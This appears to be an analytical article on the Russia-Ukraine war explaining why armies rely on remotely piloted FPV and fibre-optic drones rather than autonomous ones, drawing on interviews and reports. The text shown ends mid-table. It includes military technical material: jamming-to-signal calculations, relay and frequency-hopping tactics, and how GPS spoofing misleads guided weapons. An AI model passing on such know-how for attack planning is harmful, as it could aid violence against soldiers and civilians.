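# Why armies at war choose remotely piloted drones over autonomous ones

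## What armies fly today and how much of it is autonomous

A military drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with no crew aboard. In the war since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the most common armed type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small and usually single-use attack aircraft. Its pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies it into the target, where an explosive charge goes off. It is remotely piloted because a person steers it by radio or cable throughout the attack. A fully autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks a target without a person approving the attack.

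Ukrainian companies sell small onboard computers that take over part of the pilot's work, and both the Ukrainian and Russian armies now fly drones with such equipment. But in late 2026 people still steer most small attack drones. Some analysts attribute this to the limits of the machines, others to money, supply, law or habit. Nearly all the public figures come from the war in Ukraine, and most of those come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the numbers look.

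### An FPV attack from request to impact

An FPV attack usually begins with a reconnaissance drone, whose crew of two or three watches the enemy's positions from the air. An operations centre then passes target data to the FPV team. RSI Europe, a manufacturer that also trains such teams, names three core members. The navigator leads the team, talks to the operations centre and turns its data into instructions for the others. The explosives engineer mounts and connects the charge, often out of cover, which makes this the most dangerous job in a team that works from a fixed position. The pilot flies the FPV drone. If the team uses a relay drone to extend its radio range, a fourth person has to keep that drone in the air.

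Once the attack drone is in the air, the pilot depends heavily on the navigator. Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on an FPV team in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and describes the work in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. To save money, the drones there carried no compass, satellite receiver or inertial sensors, so the pilot found the way by knowing the ground and listening to the navigator. The navigator usually had the FPV picture alongside video from other drones tracking the target. RSI Europe's analyst adds that the pilot may never see the target directly, and may aim to the right of a certain tree because the navigator says so.

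The end of the flight is often the hardest part because, as the drone descends, hills and buildings start to block the radio link to a pilot who may be 10 kilometres away. Some pilots make the drone climb first, then point it at the target and let momentum carry it in after they lose control. In good conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. Of the drones it launched, 43% hit the intended target and detonated. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30% when it includes requests the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference. These figures come from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting, so they are not an average for the army.

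It is harder to tell who decides to strike than who flies the drone. A paper on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, argues that an FPV drone gives a single pilot the targeting decisions that doctrine divides among several people. The teams that Jajcay and RSI Europe describe spread the decision more widely: commanders order the mission, the navigator points out the target, and the pilot can still turn away while the link holds. "Human control" here means control by some five to seven people, not counting the operations centre. Teams of this size are a heavy demand on a short-handed army, and RSI Europe estimates that a coordinated attack with six FPV drones needs six complete teams. Longer-range missions take a similar crew. The one in Euromaidan Press' *Two targets and ammo with one drone*, which hunts Russian vehicles far behind the front, consists of a pilot, a navigator,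 a technician and a sapper.

### Four degrees of control

A computer can take over any of three jobs in an attack: flying to the area, choosing the target and steering the final approach. Drones fall into four degrees of control, depending on which of these jobs a person does and which a computer does.

| Degree of control | Flight to the area | Choice of target | Last few hundred metres |
|---|---|---|---|
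| Fully manual | Pilot | Pilot and team | Pilot |
| Terminal guidance | Pilot | A person, from the live video | Onboard computer |
| Automatic navigation to an area | Onboard computer | A person, before launch or on arrival | Pilot or onboard computer |
| Full autonomy | Onboard computer | Onboard computer | Onboard computer |

The middle rows differ in which part of the flight is automated, so they aren't increasing levels of autonomy. A long-range drone may fly itself to coordinates that a planner entered before take-off, while an FPV drone may need a pilot for almost the whole trip and then fly the last stretch by itself.

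The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Terminal guidance doesn't meet this definition, because a person has already selected the target. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) argues that the American definition is still too broad, since it covers missile-interception systems and even landmines, which armies have used for decades. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition in 2017, reserving the word for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and said it owned no fully autonomous weapons.

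Everyday usage in Ukraine is looser than either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. It found that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", so the word can cover even the first row of the table. In December 2024, for instance, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS treats the operation as a step towards autonomous warfare, although people steered the machines remotely.

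Drones that do have some automation are described just as loosely. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes an "autonomous drone", the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, that dozens of Ukrainian units were using in October 2026. A pilot flies it and selects the target, and its computer takes over for the last 500 metres, which is terminal guidance in the table's terms. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses such "last mile targeting" separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement, because criticisms of one kind of system do not always apply to another. For example, doubting that a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian is not in itself an objection to a computer that follows a tank the pilot has marked.

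As for the last row, CSIS, whose figures run to the end of 2024, found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield and gave immature technology as the main reason. *Game of drones* (2025), a commentary from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, reports that by October 2025 Ukraine had begun testing drones that detect and attack vehicles by themselves, but a person at a command post still decided whether to strike. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), a September 2026 report from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, describes AI as helping with navigation and target recognition but still unable to replace the operator fully.

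### From camera drones to machine vision

Commercial quadcopters came first. In spring 2022 Ukrainian units used Chinese-made DJI Mavic camera drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 kilometres away (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping the MilTech War*). Russia answered with truck-mounted jammers, which drown a radio signal in stronger noise. Both sides began flying FPV drones in late 2022 and relied on them by 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Ukraine was also short of artillery shells in 2023. Meanwhile, jammers shrank to between 1 and 30 kilograms. In June 2024 Renic and Christensen judged that small, cheap drones had changed the battlefield more than the large military models of earlier wars (*Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict*, 2024). That summer Russia introduced fibre-optic drones, which a pilot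 steers through a thin glass cable that jammers cannot affect. OSW reports that Ukraine had tried the cable by 2023, dropped it in favour of machine vision (software that picks out or follows objects in the camera picture) and returned to it in spring 2025. Machine vision also spread that year.

### How many drones, and how many steer themselves

Ukraine made 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned to make 7 million in 2026, according to *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Defence Ministry gave similar figures for 2025 and 2026. Most of these are FPV drones. In December 2025 the defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said the armed forces had received 3 million FPV drones that year, almost two and a half times as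 many as in 2024 (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*).

Shmyhal's ratio implies that the forces received a little over 1.2 million FPV drones in 2024. CSIS puts production that year at more than 1.5 million, and Kostiuk and colleagues put it at more than 2 million. The figures may differ partly because some drones were built but not delivered that year. Some of the difference may also come from confusing FPV drones with drones in general, since OSW gives 2.2 million as the 2024 total for all types.

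Capacity figures are higher still and are easy to mistake for output. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put capacity above 8 million FPV drones a year, spread over more than 160 companies. TechRadar later reported 10 million drones a year, but used that number for both capacity and output. Public estimates for Russia come mainly from Ukraine. In a statement carried by RBC-Ukraine (2026), Ukraine's General Staff expected Russia to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before.

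Drones also do most of the damage at the front, though the published percentages measure different things. OSW attributes to drones 70 to 80% of Russian casualties and nearly 85% of the military targets that Ukraine destroys along the front line. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a rise from under 10% of casualties in 2022 to more than 70 to 80% by 2025, citing an interview with a single Ukrainian platoon commander. The National Security and Defense Council credited FPV drones alone with 60% of Russian losses in January 2026. By September, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov was putting drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95% (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Because his figure counts strikes rather than casualties, the step from 80% to 95% need not mean that drones' share grew. A tally that credits the last weapon to arrive would also overstate the FPV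 drone's share, since most of the team's missions in Jajcay's log went against targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit.

There is far less evidence on automatic guidance. The only usable figure, from CSIS, is that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 "AI-enhanced" drones in 2024, a year in which the country built nearly 2 million drones. That is about one in 200, and the term "AI-enhanced" doesn't make clear which functions the computer performed. There is no reliable public count for Ukraine or Russia in 2025 or 2026. NPR's "dozens" refers to the units using such drones, so it doesn't tell us how many drones there were. There is better data on fibre-optic drones, which a person pilots through a cable. In September 2026, *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth. At least in that force,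 drones piloted by cable had become the standard weapon while machine vision was on the market.

Even a ministry willing to count its drones with autonomous functions would find it difficult. Many guidance computers are separate modules, some smaller than a bar of soap, that fit many airframes, so a count of drone models can miss them. Ukraine also classifies most of its drone contracts.

### Who chooses the drones

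The Ministry of Defence buys most of the drones. Its procurement agency supplied 2.4 million of the 3 million FPV drones that Shmyhal reported for 2025, mostly under direct contracts with manufacturers. Since June 2025, brigades in key sectors have also been able to choose FPV drones from about a dozen approved makers on DOT-Chain Defence, the ministry's online ordering platform. They had received 200,000 drones through it by late December. Volunteer groups fill gaps with money from public appeals, as they have since the first months of the invasion, when official supply fell well short. As a result, the Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's separate drone branch, have more than 250 models, by OSW's count. Since December 2024, suppliers have needed certificates and expert approval for each model, which has slowed purchases.

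Within a unit, commanders decide which weapon to use against each target. Jajcay suspected that they often sent FPV drones because they had them, even when a mortar would have done the job for less money. Pilots have little say over which drones are bought, but they can resist using them. Several whom Jajcay met resisted flying fibre-optic drones because the cable restricts how they can turn.

All this limits what anyone can infer from the numbers, because a purchase shows a preference only if the buyer had a real alternative. Pilots who are issued manual drones did not choose them, and the ministry's budget limited what it could buy. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in June 2025 that Ukraine could make about 8 million unmanned systems a year but lacked the money, the defence publisher Janes reported. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that the state can afford about a third of what its arms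 industry could produce. A buyer short of money may choose two basic drones over one with extra electronics, whatever it thinks of machine vision.

Ukraine's adoption of fibre-optic drones comes closer to a free choice. Ukraine knew about both fibre-optic control and machine vision by 2023 and put machine vision first. It turned to fibre-optic drones in 2025, after Russian units had used them to great effect. Ukraine was still under pressure from Russia's success when it made the change, and its units also kept using drones guided by machine vision.

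Sources disagree about why armies use so few autonomous drones. OSW blames poor camera pictures and software that cannot reliably steer a drone into the weak spot of a tank. Kostiuk and colleagues describe forces that put reliability, speed and cost ahead of full automation. But CSIS reports that drones with automatic guidance succeed several times as often as manual ones. If that is right, poor performance alone cannot explain why Ukraine bought so few of them in 2024. Better software should change what armies buy if weak software is the obstacle, but if the obstacle is money, a cheaper module would be enough. Either way, a person might still approve strikes, as the Ukrainian forces in CSIS's study intended.

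## Radio jamming and the fibre-optic answer to it

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links. One carries commands from the pilot's controller to a receiver on the drone, and the other carries video from a small transmitter on the drone to the pilot's goggles. Losing either link usually ends the attack, because the pilot can no longer steer the drone or can no longer see where it is going.

To block both the control link and the video link, a jammer has to overwhelm the receiver of each. The control receiver is on the drone, so a jammer near the target becomes more effective as the drone approaches. The video receiver is with the pilot, often kilometres behind the front, where noise from the enemy's side is much weaker. But the drone's video transmitter is also weak, and video takes up far more of the radio spectrum than steering commands. Altman (2025), in *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic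 Drone War*, interviewed the commander of the drone battalion in the Azov Brigade, a National Guard unit, who uses the call sign Yas. Yas said Russian forces had learned to jam both the control channels and the standard video frequencies.

Both links also fail near the ground, even where nobody is jamming. At the frequencies these drones use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines. A drone 100 metres up may have a clear path to an antenna 10 kilometres away and lose it when it drops behind a row of trees. Waves that bounce off the ground weaken the signal further, because at low angles they partly cancel the waves that arrive directly. Some pilots then resort to letting the drone dive on momentum, but Jajcay found that this is much less accurate against targets as small as a doorway or a basement entrance.

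### How a small jammer overpowers a distant pilot

A jammer doesn't have to decode the pilot's commands. It transmits noise on the same frequency, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone's receiver can no longer pick the commands out. In free space, with nothing in the way, a transmission spreads over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away picks up a quarter of the power. Dividing the power that arrives from the jammer by the power that arrives from the controller gives the jamming-to-signal ratio:

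jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / controller power) × (controller distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are distances to the drone. The formula assumes that the two transmitters have equal antennas and use the same band of frequencies.

Suppose a 1-watt controller is 10 kilometres from the drone and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from it. The jammer has ten times the power, and being ten times closer gives it another factor of 100. At the drone, the noise is therefore 1,000 times as strong as the commands, and the pilot would need a 1,000-watt transmitter to match it. Most of the jammer's advantage comes from being close, since even a 1-watt jammer in the same place would produce noise 100 times as strong as the commands.

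The formula also shows why a drone usually gets part of the way. If the pilot and the 10-watt jammer are 11 kilometres apart and the drone flies straight from the pilot towards the jammer, the pilot's signal is still ten times as strong as the noise after the first kilometre. The two are equal after about 2.6 kilometres, and at the halfway point the noise is ten times as strong as the signal. Different links break at different ratios. An analogue picture gradually dissolves into static, while a good digital link can recover commands from noise several times stronger than the signal.

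Conditions at the front can raise or lower the ratio. Hills and trees tend to weaken the distant pilot's signal more than the noise from a nearby jammer. But soldiers who don't know which channel a drone is using have to spread their jammer's power over many. A 10-watt jammer that covers ten channels equally puts 1 watt into each, so the ratio in the example falls from 1,000 to 100.

### What one team lost to jamming

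Jajcay's record of one team's attacks shows how often this happened. The table gives the outcomes of the team's sorties; the last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and detonated | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the charge did not detonate | about 10% |
| Lost to Ukrainian jamming that the team had no warning of | about 3% |
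| Lost to interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Other failures, such as dead batteries, crashes and misses | about 10% |

Enemy jamming caused more than half of the failures. If the sorties lost to jamming and interference had succeeded as often as the others, the team would have hit targets with about 68% of its drones instead of 43%. This gives a rough estimate of how much a jam-proof link would have helped these pilots.

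The 31% could have been lower, because commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where enemy jammers were almost certainly working. But the figure excludes attacks that jamming prevented. When Ukrainian forces announced that they were about to switch on their own jammers, the team's drones stayed on the ground, sometimes for hours. As many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies in the busiest sectors, and a team might wait half an hour for one to come free. Infantry with portable jammers often switched them on when they heard any drone, without checking whose it was.

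Jajcay kept his own count and defined a hit strictly, which is rare in this war, but he doesn't give the number of sorties, so readers can't tell how much chance affected the percentages. The drones used cheap, unencrypted analogue radios, and a team with better radios might have lost fewer drones. His record shows that jamming could be the largest cause of failure for a trained team in heavy fighting.

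Other figures from the front are much higher. In September 2025, on the day Ukraine honours its electronic warfare specialists, Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claimed in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that its electronic warfare suppressed up to 95% of enemy drones. Two weeks later, in *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025), the same corps, also called the 7th Rapid Response Corps, reported up to 400 FPV attacks a day in its area and said 90 to 95% missed their targets. This time it credited a centre that combines jamming with air defence, drones and intelligence. If all these defences together stop 90 to 95% of attacks, jamming alone probably stops fewer. Yas, who was attacking rather than defending, told Altman that a radio drone's chance of reaching its target could drop to 30%, partly because of crowded frequencies.

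### Changing frequencies and adding relay drones

The cheapest response to a jammer is to move to a frequency it doesn't cover. Yas described how Russian engineers learn to jam a control channel, their army quickly distributes the new equipment, and Ukrainian units then move to another channel. For *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, Gosselin-Malo (2025) interviewed an analyst from Typhoon, a National Guard drone unit, who looks for gaps in the frequencies Russian jammers cover and tells the pilots which channels still work. When a pilot loses control ten minutes into a flight, the unit compares the drone's height, route and frequency with earlier losses to find out why. The analyst said that by November 2025 many Russian systems could cover almost all the frequencies.

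Some radios change channel many times a second in a pattern shared only by the transmitter and receiver, a method called frequency hopping. In mid-2025 Jajcay expected frequency hopping and digital transmission to make links more reliable, but both were still rare on FPV drones because manufacturers used cheap parts.

A relay drone reduces the distance in the formula. It hovers between the pilot and the attack drone and retransmits the pilot's signal. In the example above, a 1-watt relay 1 kilometre from the attack drone cuts the ratio from 1,000 to 10. If the relay is 100 metres away, the commands arrive ten times as strong as the noise. Yas's battalion places relays directly above the target. It once landed one on the roof of a building before flying an attack drone inside, and Yas said the picture was perfect.

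The relay still has to receive the pilot's signal, and a jammer can cut that link if the relay flies close to it and uses the same frequency. Even with these improvements, state-supplied radio drones could rarely work more than 5 to 8 kilometres beyond the line of contact, Yas said in May 2025. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that Russian developers had introduced fibre-optic FPV drones that act as relays for other aircraft, extending the reach of Russian tactical drones to as much as 60 kilometres.

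### Steering through a glass cable

A fibre-optic drone replaces both radio links with a single strand of glass. A converter on the drone turns the video into pulses of light, equipment at the pilot's end turns them back into a picture, and commands travel the other way through the same strand. The drone unwinds the cable from a spool it carries, so the cable settles on the ground instead of dragging behind it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that manufacturers leave out the radio modules, antennas and video transmitter. They use bare fibre, without the sheath that protects an internet cable.

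A jammer's noise can't get into the optical fibre, and hills and buildings don't block the signal because the light follows the cable. Distance also weakens the signal much less. Good telecommunications fibre loses about 5% of its light per kilometre, so roughly a tenth remains after 50 kilometres. In free space, a radio signal at 50 kilometres has 1/2,500 of the strength it had at 1 kilometre.

A fibre-optic drone gives its pilot a sharp picture until impact. According to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*, the clearer picture also makes inflatable dummy vehicles easier to identify. The drone gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. It also saves the power a radio transmitter would use, so a pilot can land it beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle to pass. Russian crews often use a fibre-optic model called Knyaz Vandal for such ambushes, according to Ukrainska Pravda.

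The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. In May 2025 Azov's pilots were flying up to 15 kilometres by cable, and Yas knew of Russian drones that could reach 30. By January 2026 most Ukrainian units worked at 15 to 25 kilometres. A technician who winds spools for the Russian army told its television channel, Zvezda, that 10 kilometres had once been a serious achievement and that 50 was now being discussed (*Дроновод сообщил об увеличении дальности оптоволоконных БПЛА в пять раз*, 2026). In November Safronov reported that Jiangxi Guangbo Optoelectronic Technology was offering 100-kilometre spools on the Russian market (*Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026), though this doesn't prove that anyone has hit a target at that distance.

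A spool of fibre-optic cable weighs more than a kilogram, on a type of drone that carries at most about 1.5 kilograms of explosive. The spool slows the drone and shifts its centre of gravity, so manufacturers have to rebalance weight, thrust and battery use. Any weight they save on the spool can go into a bigger charge or battery.

In May 2025, Yas put the price of a fibre-optic drone with a range of up to 10 kilometres at about $1,200. Jajcay gave a similar estimate in the same period, at about twice the price of a radio model with the same range. The cost per target hit is a separate calculation, since a jammer can bring down a cheap drone before it reaches its target.

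Supply held Ukraine back more than price did. Yas said in May 2025 that good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months, while others hastily resold Chinese parts they didn't understand. Some left the radio on, so soldiers had to switch it off. Russia orders ready-wound spools from China and adapts its drones to fit them. Ukrainian companies had to learn to wind their own, mostly on homemade machines, and a kink or an uneven layer ruins the spool. Manufacturers told Ukrainska Pravda that even a momentary power cut could spoil a whole batch. The supply problem persisted in September 2026, when the Ukrainian manufacturer 3DTech complained in RBC-Ukraine's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* (2026) of imported components and too few staff.

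The cable limits how the pilot can fly. A drone that circles or doubles back may tangle it, and one that flies too close to a tree or a power line may snag it. If the cable breaks, the pilot loses control and video at once. DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) notes that the cables can also become visible, and a visible cable leads back towards the crew. Jajcay, who never flew fibre-optic drones himself, heard that they were harder to fly than radio drones. Yas warned that mishandling could tear the cable or set off the charge.

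In Yas's experience, a fully working fibre-optic drone had about a 50% chance of hitting its target, compared with the 68% calculated above for Jajcay's team without jamming. The comparison is loose because the two units fought in different places and counted differently, but it is consistent with fibre optics removing jamming as a cause of failure while adding a few others.

### Why cable came before machine vision

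Jamming is the strongest practical argument for autonomous drones, because a drone that needs no instructions after launch has no link for the enemy to jam. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Ukraine began working on machine vision because too many drones were losing their pilot's signal before they reached the target. Russia and Ukraine had both been developing the technology since at least mid-2023, but in 2024 and early 2025 both ran into trouble with it and concentrated on mass-producing fibre-optic drones.

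Russia struggled with automatic targeting in the Lancet-3, an attack drone that was supposed to lock on to a target by itself. In footage published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other videos showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none showed them attacking camouflaged targets. Russian developers were working on fibre-optic drones at the same time, and the Institute for the Study of War thinks they probably wanted an advantage that didn't depend on machine vision maturing. Cable control was much simpler to develop, because armies have guided missiles by wire for decades and a drone on a cable doesn't need training images or software to distinguish a truck from a bush.

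In Ukraine, the head of one drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms in summer 2024. Another manufacturer, which had been testing machine vision for almost two years, said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". Its drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target 500 metres away. The technology worked better on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances.

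The same two manufacturers described a more basic problem with terminal guidance, which helps only at the end of the flight. Russian forces had placed many of their jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so Ukrainian pilots could lose the link soon after launch, long before there was anything to mark. Even getting quadcopters with machine vision close enough to a target was a struggle. A cable protects the link from launch to impact. To cover the whole flight without a pilot, a drone would have had to find its own way to the area and pick out the target, a much larger task than following a vehicle that somebody has already marked.

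Fibre-optic drones also proved effective in combat. During Ukraine's campaign in Russia's Kursk region, Russian units used them to attack the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops. The drones damaged or destroyed mostly supply trucks and personnel carriers, but also American-made Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. A Ukrainian medic quoted by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said "our logistics just collapsed". This gave Ukrainian commanders an urgent reason to copy the Russian weapon. In December 2024 Ukraine's Defence Ministry showed military commands more than a dozen Ukrainian fibre-optic models, and in 2025 a Ukrainian company commander said forces were concentrating on fibre-optic drones.

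The Institute for the Study of War's account is persuasive about timing, but it rests on a few manufacturers and some combat videos. One swerving Lancet doesn't show how often such drones missed. The institute also lists causes unrelated to how well machine vision can work, such as Ukraine's shortages of investment, computing power and specialists. The choice of cable therefore shows that usable machine vision wasn't available at the price and in the numbers the armies needed in 2024 and early 2025. It is weaker evidence about the software of late 2026.

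Both armies kept pursuing automation. Russian developers announced in May 2025 that they had begun mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that steers itself to a target its operator has chosen. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Нацгвардія отримає дві моделі дронів з навігацією на основі ШІ* reported that Ukraine's National Guard would receive two drone models with AI-based navigation, the Linza and the Zoom.

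Every fibre-optic drone still needs a pilot, which remains one argument for autonomy. Typhoon's analyst said in November 2025 that the unit was short of pilots and that training a newcomer even to beginner level took at least three months. 3DTech has shown a system called Hydra for controlling a group of fibre-optic drones, which is one attempt to let each crew do more while keeping the cable.

### How far the cable has spread

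Fibre-optic drones spread unevenly at first. In May 2025 Yas said they made up less than 5% of the Azov Brigade's drones, the smallest share of any type. Less than two months later Ihor Raikov, who ran the drone unit of Khartiia, another National Guard brigade, said they probably flew half of the missions that would otherwise go to FPV drones, according to NV's *Ukraine’s drone mastery overwhelms Russia’s numerical superiority* (2025). In January 2026 the head of an analytical section at a Ukrainian centre told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic drones were at most 15% of all drones along the whole line of contact. These figures are not directly comparable, because Azov's is a share of one brigade's drones, Khartiia's is a share of missions, and the third apparently includes reconnaissance drones and bombers.

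Deliveries were rising by then. Ukraine's outgoing defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said in January 2026 that the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic FPV drones since the previous July. That figure excludes drones from volunteers and those units earned through a government scheme rewarding confirmed strikes. The manufacturer of the Russian Knyaz Vandal claimed to make up to 50,000 a month of that model alone. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, admitted in January that Ukraine was only "catching up" in fibre optics.

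The National Guard's rise from about a fifth to 70% in the share of its drones that fly by cable, which Vivdych reported in September 2026, is therefore a large change. The figure appears to come from the Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, because Vivdych's article carries the same video interview as *Олександр Півненко* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The figure has no starting date and refers only to the drones the Guard "uses". It is very unlikely to cover every type, because reconnaissance quadcopters and reusable bombers mostly fly by radio. It most likely means that 70% of the Guard's FPV attack drones now fly by cable.

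The period also has to be inferred. An average of one-fifth would fit mid-2025, when Azov's share was under 5% and Khartiia's was near half. It would also fit the start of 2026, if the Guard was then slightly ahead of the rest of the front. Either way, the share more than tripled in roughly eight to fifteen months.

The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and some of its brigades are unusually good at finding equipment. Raikov told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that the state directly supplied at most a third of the fibre-optic drones that units wanted. The rest came through online marketplaces, unit budgets and soldiers' own money. Units that spend their own money on these drones clearly want them, so these figures are better evidence of preference than most procurement data. But poorer brigades may want the drones just as much and have fewer of them.

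Russian forces may have gone further. In May 2026 Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator in the Kharkiv region, told a national broadcast that 90% of the drones Russian forces used for attacks in the area were fibre-optic, according to Gwara Media (2026). His figure covers only one part of the front and comes from the side under attack. In November Ukrinform's *Росіяни застосовують «Молнії» з керуванням через оптоволокно на різних ділянках фронту* (2026) reported sightings of a larger Russian drone, the fixed-wing Molniya, controlled through fibre-optic cable on several parts of the front. The technology has also spread beyond Ukraine. *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, describes its adoption by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah.

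### Defences against fibre-optic drones

Jammers don't work against a fibre-optic drone, and neither do the devices that warn soldiers by picking up radio signals, so defenders have to see or hear the drone coming. According to the U.S. Army article, existing methods of attacking the link require physical access to the cable and have had little success.

Most defences therefore try to stop the aircraft itself. Soldiers shoot at the drones, and both sides have put up physical barriers. The Kyiv Independent (2025) described kilometres-long tunnels of netting over entire roads. In a statement relayed by the Institute for the Study of War, Vadym Filashkin, head of the Donetsk regional administration, said Ukrainian forces were hanging nets along several highways, including one that Russian drones "fully control". Even so, his administration was struggling to deliver food and medical aid to three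 towns because Russian FPV drones, especially fibre-optic ones, could hit vehicles on every road into them.

Nets and gunfire work the same way against a drone whether a person or a computer is steering it. Jamming gave armies a reason to replace the remote pilot with a computer, but nets and gunfire do so only where a computer can dodge or find a gap better than a person can.

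## False satellite signals and weapons that steer by them

An autonomous drone still has to determine its position. Most long-range drones and guided shells do this with a receiver that uses radio signals from GPS or a similar satellite system. Replacing the pilot therefore removes one radio link that an enemy can jam, but the weapon often still depends on satellite signals, which are far weaker.

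### Why satellite signals are easy to drown or fake

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signals took to arrive, converts those times into distances and calculates its own position. It usually needs four satellites because it also has to correct its clock.

The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, and their signals reach the ground with roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. A GPS satellite concentrates its beam on the Earth, so it is about as strong as a 500-watt transmitter that radiates in all directions. The jamming-to-signal formula for a pilot's radio link applies here too. A 10-watt jammer 10 kilometres from the drone has a fiftieth of that power but is 2,000 times closer, so with nothing in the way its noise arrives 80,000 times as strong as the signal. Because a receiver has the pattern of the satellite's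 code in advance, it can pick the signal out of noise about a thousand times stronger, but not 80,000 times stronger.

When a satellite receiver is jammed, it loses its position, and the weapon can switch to a backup or abandon the attack. Spoofing gives no such warning, because the receiver goes on reporting a precise but false position and the weapon steers by it to the wrong place. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations* (Watling and Sylvia, 2025) describes a spoofer that sends a stronger signal on the satellites' frequency with a false location and time. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny errors in timing produce large errors in position.

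A crude false signal is fairly easy to detect. If a drone flying at 50 metres per second appears to jump 2 kilometres in a second, its computer can reject the reading as impossible. A false position that drifts from the true one by a metre each second is much harder to tell from ordinary error. Aviation Week's *LITEF Develops Resilient Receiver Against GPS Jamming, Spoofing* accordingly treats jamming as the easier threat to counter. In Ukraine, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, Russia's improved satellite receivers led electronic warfare to shift from plain noise to spoofing and corrupted data that overloads the receiver.

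### What happened to Excalibur

Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers to GPS coordinates. Ukrainian gunners used it against targets about 24 to 39 kilometres away. People choose the target, so it isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but nobody guides it after it is fired.

Watling and Sylvia report that Excalibur shells hit their targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% of the time by August 2023. They blame Russian electronic warfare for the fall. Most of the early misses happened because people reported the wrong coordinates. If such mistakes still made 30% of the shells miss, interference made about nine in ten of the remaining shells miss.

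The figure was public before their paper appeared. Patt gave it to a committee of the US House of Representatives in March 2024 (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024), and a footnote in his statement credits Jack Watling, so the two accounts count as one source. The speed of the fall is also uncertain. Patt wrote that it took six weeks, but Defense One (2024) quotes him as saying "a matter of a few months". *Electronic warfare* (2023), in The Economist, dates the change to March 2023, when shells began to miss and weeks passed without a hit.

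Better evidence comes from confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. These put the hit rate above 50% in early 2023 and below 10% some months later. The rates were based on direct observation of where shells landed, but according to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and many landed unobserved. Both accounts support a collapse in the hit rate, but not a figure as exact as 6%. Jamming may not explain the whole collapse, because guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that didn't use GPS, and the reason was unclear.

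Other satellite-guided weapons did better or declined more slowly. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports the figures for GMLRS, a guided rocket, from a RUSI study that drew on data from Ukraine's armed forces.

| Weapon | Reported share that hit the target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shell | 70% at first, 6% by August 2023 | Watling and Sylvia |
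| Excalibur shell | Over 50% in early 2023, under 10% some months later | The Washington Post |
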